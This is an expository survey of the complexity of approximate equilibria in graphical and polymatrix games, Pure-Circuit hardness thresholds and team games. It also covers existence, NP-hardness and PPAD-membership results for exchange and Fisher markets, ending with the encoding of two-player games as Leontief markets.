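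Narrow graphs are much easier if a small error is acceptable. For example, suppose the graph is a tree, each player has two actions and at most three neighbours, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Rounding every probability in an exact equilibrium to the nearest multiple of 0.01 moves it by at most 0.005. The expected payoff of each action then changes by at most 3 × 0.005 = 0.015, so the gap between a player's two actions changes by at most 0.03. Rounding the player's own probability costs at most another 0.005 in payoff, so the rounded profile is a 0.035-Nash equilibrium. An algorithm can find such an equilibrium by working up from the leaves with a 101 × 101 table for each edge, indexed by the grid probabilities of the parent and child. Each entry records whether some choice of grid probabilities for the rest of the child's subtree keeps everyone in the subtree within 0.035 of a best response.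 For a permitted error of ε, the running time is polynomial in the number of players and 1/ε.

Similar tables, over small groups of players, work on graphs of constant pathwidth and degree. PPAD-completeness on such graphs therefore applies to errors smaller than any inverse polynomial, where one probability can encode many bits. Ortiz and Irfan found an approximation scheme for graphical games with a constant number of actions on trees. For polymatrix games, Barman, Ligett and Piliouras gave a quasi-polynomial scheme on trees, and Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani gave one for games with a constant number of actions on graphs of bounded treewidth. Treewidth is like pathwidth, except that the sweep may branch.

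### Constant error and Pure-Circuit

On graphs that are not narrow, hardness extends to constant errors. Rubinstein proved that, for some constant ε, solving generalized circuits with error ε at every gate is PPAD-hard. When each player has a bounded number of neighbours, the gadgets increase the error by only a constant factor, so two-action polymatrix games are also PPAD-hard to solve to within a smaller constant error. This rules out a PTAS unless PPAD is contained in P. Rubinstein did not compute the constant, which would be extremely small, so the theorem left open whether a fast algorithm could reach an error of 0.001, for example.

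To obtain useful constants, Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2022), in *Pure-Circuit*, replaced the nine gate types of generalized circuits with two. Each wire has the value 0, 1 or ⊥ (undetermined), every wire is the output of exactly one gate, and the wires may form cycles:

| Gate | Rule |
|---|---|
| NOR, with inputs u, v and output w | w = 1 if u = v = 0; w = 0 if u or v is 1; otherwise w is arbitrary |
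| PURIFY, with input u and outputs v, w | v = w = u if u is 0 or 1; if u = ⊥, at least one of v and w is 0 or 1 |

As an example, let PURIFY take u and output v and w, and let NOR compute u from v and w. If u = 0, then v and w are both 0 and NOR gives u = 1. If u = 1, then both are 1 and NOR gives u = 0. Both cases are contradictions, so u = ⊥, and PURIFY then makes at least one of v and w a proper bit. Neither can be 1, since NOR would give u = 0, and they cannot both be 0, since NOR would give u = 1. So one of them is 0 and the other is ⊥.

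Without PURIFY the problem would be trivial, because setting every wire to ⊥ satisfies all the logic gates. PURIFY replaces the step in older proofs that extracts bits from a number, but it guarantees far less, since it does not determine which output is a bit or which bit it is. The NOR rule must also hold when one input is 1 and the other is ⊥. Deligkas and colleagues call this property robustness and show that the problem becomes easy without it, because one can repeatedly pick a cycle, set its wires to ⊥ and remove them, and then evaluate the remaining gates in order. Negation is necessary too, since setting every wire to 1 satisfies any circuit made only of PURIFY, AND and OR gates.

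The hardness proof starts from a version of Sperner's lemma on an N-dimensional grid with M positions along each side. A Boolean circuit gives every grid point N signs, one for each coordinate. The sign for a coordinate is + where that coordinate is 1 and − where it is M. The task is to find neighbouring points that between them show both signs in every coordinate. The reduction to Pure-Circuit has four stages:

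1. For each coordinate, M wires represent a position by the number of 1s among them. Trees of PURIFY gates make 3NM² copies of every wire. At most one copy of each wire is ⊥, so at most NM copies of the whole point contain an undetermined wire.
2. Each copy of the point feeds its own copy of the sign circuit.
3. For each coordinate, AND and OR gates sort the resulting signs, with 0 for − and 1 for +, by acting as minimum and maximum.
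4. M widely spaced entries of the sorted list become the values of the coordinate's M wires.

With N = 2 and M = 4 there are 96 copies, of which at most eight are spoiled. The undetermined signs are next to each other in the sorted list, so at most one of the widely spaced entries can be ⊥. The positions in the unspoiled copies therefore differ by at most 1 in each coordinate. Suppose these copies all had the sign + in some coordinate. Then almost the whole sorted list would be 1, so all M wires would be 1 and the position would be M, where the sign must be −. This is a contradiction, and a similar one arises if the signs are all −, so the unspoiled copies solve the Sperner problem. The sorting stage needs robustness because the minimum of 0 and ⊥ has to be 0.

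### Simulating the gates with two-action players

In the reduction to polymatrix games, each wire becomes a player with actions 0 and 1. Playing 0 or 1 with certainty represents that bit, and any other strategy represents ⊥. A player's payoff depends only on the inputs of the gate that produces its wire, so one can check each gate separately.

In a NOT gate, the output player earns 1 for choosing a different action from the input player. If the input player plays 0 for certain, the output player earns 1 more from action 1 than from action 0, so in an ε-well-supported equilibrium with ε < 1 it plays 1 for certain. If the input player mixes, any output satisfies the gate.

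For NOR, the output player w earns a payoff from each of its two inputs:

| | Input plays 0 | Input plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **w plays 0** | 0 | 1/2 |
| **w plays 1** | 1/6 | 0 |

When both inputs play 0, w earns 1/3 from action 1 and nothing from action 0. When at least one input plays 1, w earns at least 1/2 from action 0 and at most 1/6 from action 1. The correct action is ahead by at least 1/3 in both cases, even if the other input mixes. (Deligkas and colleagues use the equivalent table for AND, with the input columns exchanged.)

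The PURIFY gadget has two output players, v and w, who earn something only by matching the input player u. v earns 1/3 for matching a 0 and 1 for matching a 1, while w earns 1 for matching a 0 and 1/3 for matching a 1. If u plays 1 with probability q, then v is indifferent at q = 1/4 and w at q = 3/4. At q = 1/2, v expects 1/2 from action 1 and 1/6 from action 0, and this gap of 1/3 grows with q. By symmetry, w's expected payoff from action 0 exceeds that from action 1 by at least 1/3 whenever q ≤ 1/2. So for any ε below 1/3, at least one of the two plays a definite bit whatever u does.

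Finding an ε-well-supported equilibrium of a two-action polymatrix game is PPAD-hard for every ε < 1/3, even if the graph is bipartite and no player has more than three neighbours.

### Thresholds for games with two actions

Simple algorithms match this bound and several others from Pure-Circuit. The table gives the errors below which finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard and the errors at which a polynomial-time algorithm exists. Total payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and d is the largest number of players who affect any one player.

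| Two-action games | Notion of equilibrium | Hard below | Easy at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymatrix | well-supported | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Polymatrix | ε-Nash | 0.088 | 0.191 |
| Graphical, fixed d ≥ 2 | well-supported | 1 − 2/(2ᵈ + 1) | 1 − 2/(2ᵈ + 1) |
| Graphical, any constant d | well-supported | 1 | 1 |
| Graphical, any constant d | ε-Nash | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The algorithm for well-supported equilibria in polymatrix games repeatedly looks for a player with an action that is within 1/3 of the best whatever the others do, fixes that action and updates the game. When no such player is left, every remaining player plays each action with probability 1/2. For any one of these players, let φ be the payoff of action 0 minus that of action 1. Payoffs are sums over neighbours, so φ is linear in the neighbours' probabilities. If φ is largest when the neighbours play one combination of actions, it is smallest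 when they all switch. The largest value lies between 1/3 and 1 and the smallest between −1 and −1/3. At uniform play φ is the average of the two, so it lies between −1/3 and 1/3, and both actions are within 1/3 of the best.

General graphical games lose this protection because payoffs can depend on combinations of actions. *Tight Inapproximability for Graphical Games* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2022) uses a PURIFY gadget in which d players first copy the input u. The output player v earns 1 for playing 0 if at least one copy plays 0, and λ = 1 − 2/(2ᵈ + 1) for playing 1 if all copies play 1. The other output player, w, has the same payoffs with 0 and 1 exchanged. With d = 2, λ is 0.6. If the probability that both copies play 1 is at most 1/4, v expects at least 0.75 from action 0 and at most 0.15 from action 1. If that probability exceeds 1/4, the probability that both copies play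 0 must be below 1/4, and w prefers action 1 by more than 0.6. With ten copies, λ is about 0.998. Since λ approaches 1 as d grows, finding an ε-well-supported equilibrium is PPAD-hard for every constant ε < 1. This covers every non-trivial guarantee, because any profile is a 1-well-supported equilibrium.

The threshold for ε-Nash equilibria cannot exceed 1/2, because if every player mixes evenly between two actions, each plays a best response half the time and loses at most 1 otherwise. To prove hardness just below 1/2, the reduction must tolerate players who make the wrong choice almost half the time. It represents each wire by a group of k players, and the value is 1 if every member plays 1 with probability slightly above 1/2. The members of the next group respond to the majority of the group before them, which is almost certainly right if k is large. For an error of 0.4, the proof uses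 k = 8,619. An AND gate then has 17,238 input players, and each output player's payoff table has 2 to the power 17,239 entries. That number does not grow with the instance, so the reduction formally takes polynomial time, although the tables are too large to write out. At small degrees the hardness threshold for ε-Nash equilibria may well be lower than 1/2.

Deligkas and colleagues use only payoffs of 0 and 1 in this last construction. They conjecture that 1/2 is also the threshold for graphical games with more than two actions. Their lower bounds also hold for these games, because one can duplicate actions, but as of 2022 an algorithm with error 1/2 was known only for the polymatrix case. For well-supported equilibria in polymatrix games with more than two actions, the threshold could lie anywhere between 1/3 and 1.

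### The gap for ε-Nash equilibria in polymatrix games

The hardness bound of about 0.088 (exactly 2√73 − 17) comes from how fast errors shrink along a chain of NOT gates. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, a player whose better action leads by γ in payoff can play the other one with probability up to ε/γ. If the next player in the chain has to do the opposite, its better action leads by at least 1 − 2ε/γ. For ε = 0.08, a lead of 0.25 becomes 0.36, then 0.56, 0.71 and 0.78, and approaches 0.8, but a lead below 0.2 might shrink. An AND or PURIFY gadget works if its output has a lead above this critical value, because a chain of NOT gates can then amplify it. At ε ≈ 0.088, the smallest lead that the AND gadget guarantees equals the critical value for that ε, so the argument no longer works.

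On the algorithmic side, a variant of the algorithm for well-supported equilibria had achieved 1/5. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, October 2026) reduced this to 0.191. In its algorithm, every player plays action 1 with probability 0.191, 0.5 or 0.809. All players begin undecided, at 0.5. If the same action is better for a player however its undecided neighbours end up playing, the player switches to playing that action with probability 0.809, and can lose at most 0.191.

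Suppose a player never settles. Let c be the difference between its two actions' payoffs when its undecided neighbours mix evenly, and let s be the most those neighbours can change that difference in either direction. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so |c| + s ≤ 1. The undecided neighbours play each action with probability between 0.191 and 0.809, so they can shift the difference by at most 0.618s. Since the player never settles, this shift can reverse the sign of the difference, so |c| ≤ 0.618s. The two inequalities give |c| ≤ 0.382, so a player who mixes evenly loses at most half of that, or 0.191. Nobody knows at what accuracy between 0.088 and 0.191 the problem becomes easy.

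### Generalized circuits become easy at 1/6

Generalized circuits had a similar gap. Deligkas and colleagues had used Pure-Circuit to show that finding an ε-approximate solution is PPAD-hard for every ε < 0.1, but the only known algorithm set every wire to 1/2, which works for ε ≥ 1/2. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos proved that the problem is PPAD-complete for every constant ε between 0 and 1/6 and solvable in polynomial time for every constant ε ≥ 1/6.

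The older bound of 0.1 came from a PURIFY gadget that compares its input with 0.3 and with 0.7. At an input of 0.5, the constant 0.3 may come out as 0.3 + ε, leaving a difference of 0.2 − ε. The comparison is reliable only if this difference exceeds ε, so ε must be below 0.1. The new gadget instead computes a value a, roughly the negation of its input u, and compares the two by subtraction. Subtraction cuts off at 0, so u − a comes out as at most ε whenever u ≤ a, however close the two are. Either a ≤ u, which forces one output to be at least 1 − ε, or a ≥ u, which forces the other to be at most ε.

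The algorithm for ε = 1/6 uses only the values 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 and 5/6. These suffice for addition, for example. If each input is 1/6 or 1/3, the sum lies between 1/3 and 2/3, so an output of 1/2 is close enough. Otherwise the sum, capped at 1, lies between 2/3 and 1, so 5/6 is close enough. Every wire starts at 1/3, and the algorithm revises outputs as it learns more about their inputs. Revisions can lower the output of a subtraction and later raise it again, so the algorithm tracks seven states with a fixed order of refinement instead of just the four values. No wire changes state more than three times. The algorithm fixes the output of a comparison as soon as the inputs force it, and Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos prove that later refinements never force the opposite answer.

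Schuldenzucker and Seuken had noticed that an algorithm for ε = 1/6 does not automatically solve the problem for larger ε. A NOT gate's output is constrained when its input is at most ε, so a larger ε constrains more gates. An input of 0.18 with an output of 0.5 is acceptable at ε = 1/6 but not at ε = 0.2, where the output must be at least 0.8. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos therefore treat larger values of ε separately.

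Reductions from generalized circuits can start from an error of at most 1/6, and any loss in the gadgets lowers the result further. Deligkas and colleagues calculated that their bound of 0.1 for circuits would have given only 0.05 for well-supported equilibria in polymatrix games. With the same loss, 1/6 would give about 0.083, while Pure-Circuit gives 1/3 directly. Older hardness proofs based on generalized circuits remain valid and now start from a larger constant, but proving hardness at large errors requires starting from Pure-Circuit or using some special structure of the target problem.

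### Zero-sum payoffs and teams

A polymatrix game is easy at any accuracy if the players' payoffs add up to zero at every outcome, because linear programming then finds an exact equilibrium for any number of players. The program chooses a mixed strategy and a number tᵢ for each player i, and minimises the sum of the tᵢ. Its constraints require tᵢ to be at least the expected payoff of each of player i's actions against the others' strategies, and they are linear because each payoff is a sum over neighbours. Each tᵢ is at least player i's expected payoff, and these payoffs add up to zero, so the sum of the tᵢ cannot be negative. A Nash equilibrium always exists, and setting each tᵢ to player i's expected payoff there makes the sum zero. Any optimal solution therefore has tᵢ equal to player i's expected payoff for every i, which means that no player can gain by switching. The argument fails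 for three-player zero-sum games in normal form because the constraints contain products of probabilities, and those games are PPAD-hard.

Finding an equilibrium can also be hard when some players cooperate. Suppose the players form teams, with both players on an edge getting the same payoff if they are teammates and playing a zero-sum game if they are not. Cai and Daskalakis proved in 2011 that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard with three teams and left the case of two open. *The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries* (Hollender, Maystre and Nagarajan, 2024) proved that the two-team case is CLS-hard. This is a weaker result, because CLS is contained in PPAD and is probably smaller, and it applies only when the allowed error is exponentially small.

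In June 2026, *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues) and *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues) independently proved that two-team polymatrix games are PPAD-hard at inverse-polynomial error, even with two players on each team. This is the smallest hard case at that accuracy. One player against one is an ordinary zero-sum game, and with a team against a single opponent, the problem is only CLS-hard, at exponentially small error.

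In both proofs, two teams of players compete over one function f(x, y). Each variable is the probability that a two-action player plays 1. One team controls the x variables and tries to lower f, and the other controls the y variables and tries to raise it. If every term of f is a single variable or a product of two different variables, f is linear in each variable. A point where no player can improve their team's result by changing only their own variable is then exactly a Nash equilibrium.

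Bernasconi and colleagues build their proof on Pure-Circuit. Each wire q has a block of x variables and a block of y variables, and its value is 1 if the blocks are far apart and 0 if they are close together. Further x variables compute the gates. For a NOR gate, f contains a term g·(a + b − 1/2), where a and b represent the inputs and g the output. The player minimizing f sets g to 1 when a + b is below 1/2 and to 0 when it is above. For PURIFY, the thresholds are 1/4 and 3/4. The terms have very different weights, so those that pass on the gates' outputs hardly disturb the gates' computation.

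An output of 1 must push the blocks of its wire apart, and the opposition between two sides does not reliably do this. Bernasconi and colleagues therefore use a linear variational inequality, another PPAD-complete problem. The goal is to find a point z in a cube where each coordinate of the linear function Dz + c is nearly zero or pushes z against a wall of the cube. Each block contains many copies of a point, and when the output is 1, f includes the term (Dx + c)·(x − y) for every copy. If x and y are close together in a copy that nothing else disturbs, y solves the inequality. If no copy solves it, the blocks must be far apart, as the circuit requires. The reduction derives both the circuit and the inequality from the same END-OF-LINE instance, so it can translate the equilibrium back whether it yields a solution to the inequality or to the circuit.

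This construction contains products of three variables, which a polymatrix game does not allow. An exact translation cannot remove them, because quadratic functions always have a rational solution and cubic ones may not. An approximation is enough at inverse-polynomial accuracy. Both groups rewrite each product in terms of cubes such as x³, then replace each cube with a quadratic expression in extra variables. In the version of Anagnostides and colleagues, these variables select the right tangent line from a fine grid of tangents to the curve. Copying variables then removes squares, and a matching-pennies game like the one that encodes a graphical game as a two-player game reduces each team to two players.

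The result rules out an FPTAS for two-team games unless PPAD is contained in P. It leaves open whether games with a constant number of players are hard at constant error, and Anagnostides and colleagues propose a quasi-polynomial lower bound like Rubinstein's as the next goal.

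## Exchange markets and the conditions that guarantee an equilibrium

Every game in the reductions so far has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem. A market may have no equilibrium prices, so hardness results for markets need conditions that rule this out.

### Budgets, bundles and clearing

An exchange market is the Arrow-Debreu model without production. Trader i has an endowment of wᵢⱼ units of each divisible good j and a utility function, which assigns a number to every bundle of goods. At prices pⱼ, the trader's budget is the value of the endowment, Σⱼ wᵢⱼpⱼ, and an optimal bundle has the highest utility among those within the budget. The prices form a market equilibrium if each trader can receive an optimal bundle and the market clears, meaning that the total demand for every good equals its supply. Only the ratios between prices matter, since doubling every price also doubles every budget.

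For example, suppose a farmer owns two crates of apples and a baker owns one crate of bread. The farmer gets a utility of 1 from each crate of either good, and the baker wants only apples. Let a crate of bread cost 1 and a crate of apples cost p, so that the farmer's budget is 2p and the baker's is 1. If p > 1, bread is better value for the farmer, who wants 2p crates of it, but only one exists. If p < 1, the farmer wants to keep both crates of apples and the baker wants another 1/p crates, so demand exceeds supply. If p = 1, the farmer is indifferent between the goods. The baker buys one crate of apples, and the farmer spends the budget of 2 on the other crate and the bread. Both markets then clear, so the only equilibrium has equal prices.

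In a Fisher market, each buyer i has a fixed amount of money eᵢ, which is useful only for buying goods, and the goods are in fixed supply. One way to turn this into an exchange market is to treat money as another good. The buyers own the money, and an additional trader owns all the goods and wants only money. If money has price 1, buyer i has a budget of eᵢ, and the additional trader collects whatever the buyers spend.

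Reductions usually turn a Fisher market into an exchange market in another way, which adds no goods or traders. Each buyer's share of every good equals their share of the total money, so with budgets of 1, 1 and 2, the first buyer owns a quarter of every good. If there is one unit of each good and the prices are scaled to add up to the total money, each buyer's goods are worth their original budget. The optimal bundles and any mismatch between supply and demand are then the same in both markets. Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues (2026) use this translation in *Constant Inapproximability for Fisher Markets* to carry hardness from Fisher markets to exchange markets without loss of accuracy.

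### Families of utility functions

The difficulty of finding equilibrium prices depends heavily on the form of the utilities. Here xⱼ is the amount of good j in the bundle:

| Family | Utility of the bundle |
|---|---|
| Linear | a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ |
| SPLC | f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), where each fⱼ consists of straight pieces with decreasing slopes |
| Leontief | the minimum of xⱼ/dⱼ over the goods the trader needs |
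| CES | (a₁x₁^ρ + … + aₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ ≤ 1 and ρ ≠ 0 |

SPLC stands for "separable piecewise-linear concave". A trader with such a utility might get 2 per unit from the first half unit of bread, 1 per unit from any more bread, and 1.5 per unit from apples. To find an optimal bundle, the trader divides the slope of each piece by the price of its good and buys the pieces in decreasing order of this ratio, known as bang per buck, until the money runs out. If both goods cost 1 per unit and the budget is 2, the trader buys half a unit of bread and then 1.5 units of apples.

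A Leontief utility describes goods useful only in fixed proportions, such as one frame and two wheels for a bicycle. In a CES (constant elasticity of substitution) utility, the elasticity 1/(1 − ρ) measures how readily a trader replaces one good with another when their relative price changes. At ρ = 1 the utility is linear, and as ρ tends to minus infinity it approaches the smallest of the amounts xⱼ, which is a Leontief utility with equal requirements.

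### A market with no equilibrium

The example has no equilibrium if the farmer instead owns one crate of apples and one of bread but wants only apples, while the baker owns one crate of bread and wants only bread. If both prices are positive, the farmer sells the bread and wants more apples than the one crate that exists. If either good is free, whoever wants it demands an unlimited amount. Even a rough equilibrium is impossible, because at any positive prices the baker buys back exactly one crate of bread and half the bread remains unsold.

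PPAD contains only problems that always have a solution, so finding a market equilibrium is not a PPAD problem if the input can be a market without one. The problem must therefore be restricted to markets that satisfy an easily checked condition that guarantees an equilibrium.

Arrow and Debreu proved that an equilibrium exists if utilities are continuous and quasi-concave (a mixture of two bundles is never worse than the worse of them) and two further conditions hold:

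- Every trader owns a positive amount of every good.
- No trader is ever satiated, so for every bundle there is another that the trader prefers.

The baker violates the first condition by owning no apples. Most traders in the hardness proofs also violate it. They each own only a few goods, so that their behaviour links only a few prices.

Maxfield's weaker condition, from 1997, uses a directed graph of the traders called the economy graph. An edge runs from one trader to another if the first owns a good that the second always wants more of. The graph must be strongly connected, meaning that every trader can be reached from every other by following edges. In the first example there are edges in both directions. In the second, the baker wants the farmer's bread but owns nothing the farmer wants, so there is no edge from the baker to the farmer. Arrow and Debreu's two conditions imply Maxfield's,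 because if everyone owns some of every good and always wants more of something, there are edges in both directions between every pair of traders.

*Settling the Complexity of Arrow-Debreu Equilibria in Markets with Additively Separable Utilities* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2009) explains why the condition guarantees an equilibrium in SPLC markets. Under mild assumptions, Maxfield's theorem guarantees a quasi-equilibrium, which differs from an equilibrium only in that traders with a budget of zero may receive any bundle that costs nothing. The second example has a quasi-equilibrium in which bread is free, the farmer keeps the apples and the baker receives all the bread.

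Now suppose the economy graph is strongly connected and some trader has a zero budget at a quasi-equilibrium. Not every price is zero, so another trader has a positive budget, and a path leads from the first trader to this one. Some edge on the path runs from a trader with a zero budget to one with a positive budget. The trader with a zero budget owns a good of which the other always wants more, and this good must be free, or its owner would have a positive budget. The other trader then wants an unlimited amount of it, which contradicts the quasi-equilibrium. So every trader has a positive budget, and the quasi-equilibrium is an equilibrium.

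Translating a Fisher market into an exchange market with proportional endowments gives every buyer some of every good, so only non-satiation remains to be checked. In an SPLC market, non-satiation holds if, for each buyer, the utility from some good keeps rising beyond the total supply.

### Deciding whether an equilibrium exists

Maxfield's condition is sufficient but not necessary. A farmer who owns and wants only apples and a baker who owns and wants only bread have no edge between them, yet any positive prices are an equilibrium. For linear utilities, David Gale found a necessary and sufficient condition that is easy to check. Vazirani and Yannakakis (2011), in *Market Equilibrium under Separable, Piecewise-Linear, Concave Utilities*, proved that deciding whether an SPLC market has an equilibrium is NP-complete, so these markets have no such condition unless P = NP.

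The reduction is from exact cover by 3-sets. Given n elements and n sets of three elements each, the problem is to decide whether some of the sets together contain every element exactly once. The market has one good for each set, one for each element and one more, called good 0.

A large trader owns n³ units of every good and gets a utility of 2 per unit from the first n³ units of each and 1 per unit after that. If one price were more than twice another, this trader would buy none of the more expensive good and almost all of it would go unsold, so all prices lie within a factor of 2 of each other. If prices are scaled so that the lowest is 1, the large trader buys more than n³ units only of goods that cost 1, fewer than n³ units only of goods that cost 2, and exactly n³ units of every good priced in between.

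The small traders encode the sets:

- The trader for a set owns one unit of the set's good. This trader buys, in order, 1/2 unit of good 0, 1/6 unit of each of the set's three elements, and 1/4 unit of the set's own good.
- The trader for an element owns 1/6 unit of the element's good and wants 1/12 unit of good 0.
- A final trader owns n/2 units of good 0 and wants 3/4 unit of each set's good.

The small traders want n/12 more units of good 0 than they own. Only the large trader can supply these, so good 0 costs 2. A set is chosen if its good is expensive enough for its trader to afford all three elements. If a set's good costs 2 and its elements cost 1, the trader's budget of 2 covers everything on the list, but if the good costs 1, the budget covers only the half unit of good 0. Two chosen sets cannot share an element, because their traders would want 1/3 unit of it when only 1/6 is available.

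For each set that is not chosen, 1/4 unit of its good is left over. The large trader must buy this, and does so only at a price of 1. The trader's only money for this comes from selling n/12 units of good 0 at a price of 2, which raises n/6 and pays for the leftovers of at most 2n/3 sets. So at least n/3 sets are chosen, and since they do not overlap, they cover all n elements exactly once. Conversely, an exact cover gives an equilibrium in which good 0 and the goods of the chosen sets cost 2 and all other goods cost 1. The argument still works if goods clear only to within an error of order n⁻⁵.

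Vazirani and Yannakakis prove the same result for Fisher markets, but it depends on what satiated buyers do with leftover money. The argument about shared elements requires every element to cost less than 2. At a price of 2, the element's trader would have a budget of 1/3 and could spend only 1/6 of it on the wanted amount of good 0. The proof assumes the rest goes unspent, which leaves some good partly unsold. This step fails if traders may spend leftover money on goods that are useless to them. That seems to be why Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles*, can state that a Fisher market has an equilibrium even without non-satiation. For example, if the only buyer in a market wants just half of the single unit for sale, the market clears at a price equal to the buyer's money, provided the buyer also takes the useless half.

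### Rational prices and membership in PPAD

If an SPLC market with rational data has an equilibrium, it has one with rational prices that take only polynomially many digits to write down. At any equilibrium, each trader buys some pieces of their utility functions in full, may buy others in part, and does not buy the rest. Once these three groups are known, comparing two pieces by bang per buck gives a linear condition on the prices. The spending and market-clearing equations are also linear if the variables are amounts of money rather than goods. Linear programming then finds the equilibrium, so the hard part is finding the right groups, as with the supports in a two-player game.

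Leontief markets may have only irrational equilibria. Suppose three buyers have 1 unit of money each, and there is one unit each of apples and bread. The first buyer wants only apples, the second only bread, and the third wants them in the ratio 1 to 2. If apples cost p and bread costs q, then p + q = 3, because the buyers spend all their money. The third buyer takes 1/(p + 2q) units of apples, which equals 1/(6 − p), so apples clear if

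1/p + 1/(6 − p) = 1.

This simplifies to p² − 6p + 6 = 0, whose only solution below 3 is p = 3 − √3, about 1.27. Bread then costs √3. Finding an exact equilibrium of such markets cannot be in PPAD, for the same reason as in three-player games.

Rational solutions alone do not place the SPLC problem in PPAD. Chen and colleagues claimed in 2009 that finding an approximate equilibrium is in the class, but later withdrew the claim. The difficulty is that a tiny change in price can switch a trader's whole demand from one good to another. Vazirani and Yannakakis gave a proof for exact equilibria in three steps:

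1. They divide the space of prices and allocations into tiny simplices. At each corner they compute optimal bundles for the traders and prices that put all the weight on the goods in highest demand, and they interpolate linearly in between. Finding an exact fixed point of the resulting piecewise-linear function is in PPAD.
2. The fixed point need not be close to an equilibrium, but it reveals which pieces each trader should buy in full or in part.
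3. A linear program for those pieces minimises the error in the equilibrium conditions. The fixed point shows that an error of 2⁻²ᵐ is achievable, where m bounds the number of digits in the program's solution. The minimum is either 0 or at least 2⁻ᵐ, so it must be 0.

Maxfield's condition is needed to show that no trader's budget comes too close to zero at the fixed point. The procedure cannot work for every SPLC market that has an equilibrium unless NP is contained in PPAD, which would imply NP = coNP.

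### Membership through convex optimization

*PPAD-membership for Problems with Exact Rational Solutions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for proving PPAD-membership without designing a separate rounding argument for each problem. The method uses Etessami and Yannakakis's characterization of PPAD in terms of exact fixed points of piecewise-linear circuits, which cannot multiply two variables. The paper introduces a component for these circuits, the linear-OPT-gate, which solves linear programs and some other convex optimization problems. The gate's output is guaranteed to be correct only at a fixed point of the whole circuit, which is enough for the proof.

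An exchange market with linear utilities illustrates the method, although a polynomial-time algorithm exists for that case. Each trader's optimal bundle solves a linear program, but its budget constraint contains the products xᵢⱼpⱼ, which these circuits cannot compute. A substitution due to Gale replaces each product with a single variable qᵢⱼ, the money trader i spends on good j. The constraint becomes Σⱼ qᵢⱼ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼpⱼ, which is linear. Maximising utility now means maximising the sum of (uᵢⱼ/pⱼ)qᵢⱼ, where uᵢⱼ is the trader's utility per unit of good j, and this requires division by a price. Minimising the sum of (pⱼ/uᵢⱼ)qᵢⱼ avoids the division and has the same effect, because the trader still spends only on goods that give the most utility per unit of money. The constraint must require the trader to spend the whole budget, since otherwise buying nothing would minimise the sum.

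Another program sets the prices. Let eⱼ be the money spent on good j minus its price, so eⱼ is 0 when one unit of the good clears. If eⱼ is smaller than eₖ, the program requires pⱼ to be at most εpₖ, where ε is a constant so small that any trader who wants good j prefers it to good k at those prices.

Suppose the goods do not all clear at a fixed point. Total spending equals the sum of the prices, so the eⱼ add up to 0 and the smallest is negative. Let J be the set of goods that share this smallest value. Each good in J is far cheaper than every good outside J. The existence condition for linear markets, which is related to Maxfield's, implies that some trader owns a good outside J and wants one in J. This trader is rich enough to pay for all the goods in J and spends the whole budget on them. Spending on J is therefore at least the total price of J, so the eⱼ in J cannot all be negative,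 which is a contradiction.

The same method covers SPLC markets, even when a small circuit describes a utility function with exponentially many pieces. Older proofs need a separate variable for each piece, so they do not give a polynomial-time reduction for such utilities.

### Two ways to be approximately in equilibrium

In an ε-approximate market equilibrium, every trader receives an optimal bundle, and the demand for each good differs from its supply by at most a fraction ε of the supply. This fraction is the clearing error. Alternatively, traders may receive bundles that are only (1 − δ)-optimal, meaning that each bundle is within the trader's budget and gives at least 1 − δ times the highest utility the budget allows. A market solution may use either relaxation or both.

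The farmer and baker of the first example show how much the two can differ. If apples cost 1.01 instead of 1, bread is slightly better value, so the farmer's only optimal bundle is 2.02 crates of bread, and the clearing error for bread is 102%. But if the baker still spends the whole budget on apples, buying 0.99 crates, and the farmer takes the remaining 1.01 crates and the bread, both goods clear exactly. The farmer then gets a utility of about 2.01 out of a possible 2.02, so the bundle is 99.5% optimal.

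Deligkas and colleagues argue that allowing near-optimal bundles is a more natural relaxation than allowing clearing errors. Near-optimal bundles only require buyers to accept slightly less than the best, whereas a clearing error means that someone has to deal with missing or surplus goods. Most hardness proofs for markets allow only clearing errors and require every bundle to be exactly optimal.

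## Markets with Leontief utilities as two-player games

A trader with a Leontief utility buys goods in fixed proportions, so the trader's utility level determines the whole bundle. Codenotti, Saberi and colleagues used this property in *Leontief Economies Encode Nonzero Sum Two-Player Games* to turn any two-player game into an exchange market. Each equilibrium of the game corresponds to exactly one equilibrium of the market, up to the scale of prices.

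### From a game to a market

Take a game with n rows and m columns, in which the row player earns aᵢₖ and the column player earns bᵢₖ when the players choose row i and column k. As before, we can add a constant to make every payoff positive.

The market has one trader and one good for each row and each column, and each trader owns the only unit of their own good. Row traders want only column goods, and column traders want only row goods. For each unit of utility, the trader for row i needs bᵢₖ units of each column good k, and the trader for column k needs aᵢₖ units of each row good i, where aᵢₖ and bᵢₖ are the payoffs of the row player and the column player.

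Let xᵢ and yₖ be the utility levels of the traders, and pᵢ and qₖ the prices of their goods. Each trader's income is the price of their own good, and they spend all of it:

pᵢ = xᵢ(bᵢ₁q₁ + … + bᵢₘqₘ) and qₖ = yₖ(a₁ₖp₁ + … + aₙₖpₙ).

No good can sell more than the one unit that exists:

aᵢ₁y₁ + … + aᵢₘyₘ ≤ 1 for every row good i, and b₁ₖx₁ + … + bₙₖxₙ ≤ 1 for every column good k.

A good with a positive price must sell out, so its condition holds with equality. A free good may be left over, because traders who want fixed proportions have no use for more of it.

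At an equilibrium, the goods a trader wants cannot all be free, since the trader would then demand unlimited amounts. So xᵢ is positive exactly when pᵢ is, and we can state the clearing conditions without prices. For every row i, the sum aᵢ₁y₁ + … + aᵢₘyₘ is at most 1, and it equals 1 if xᵢ > 0. The same holds for the columns, with the roles of x and y exchanged. These are complementarity conditions, meaning that at least one of two quantities must be zero (for row i, xᵢ or the unsold part of good i).

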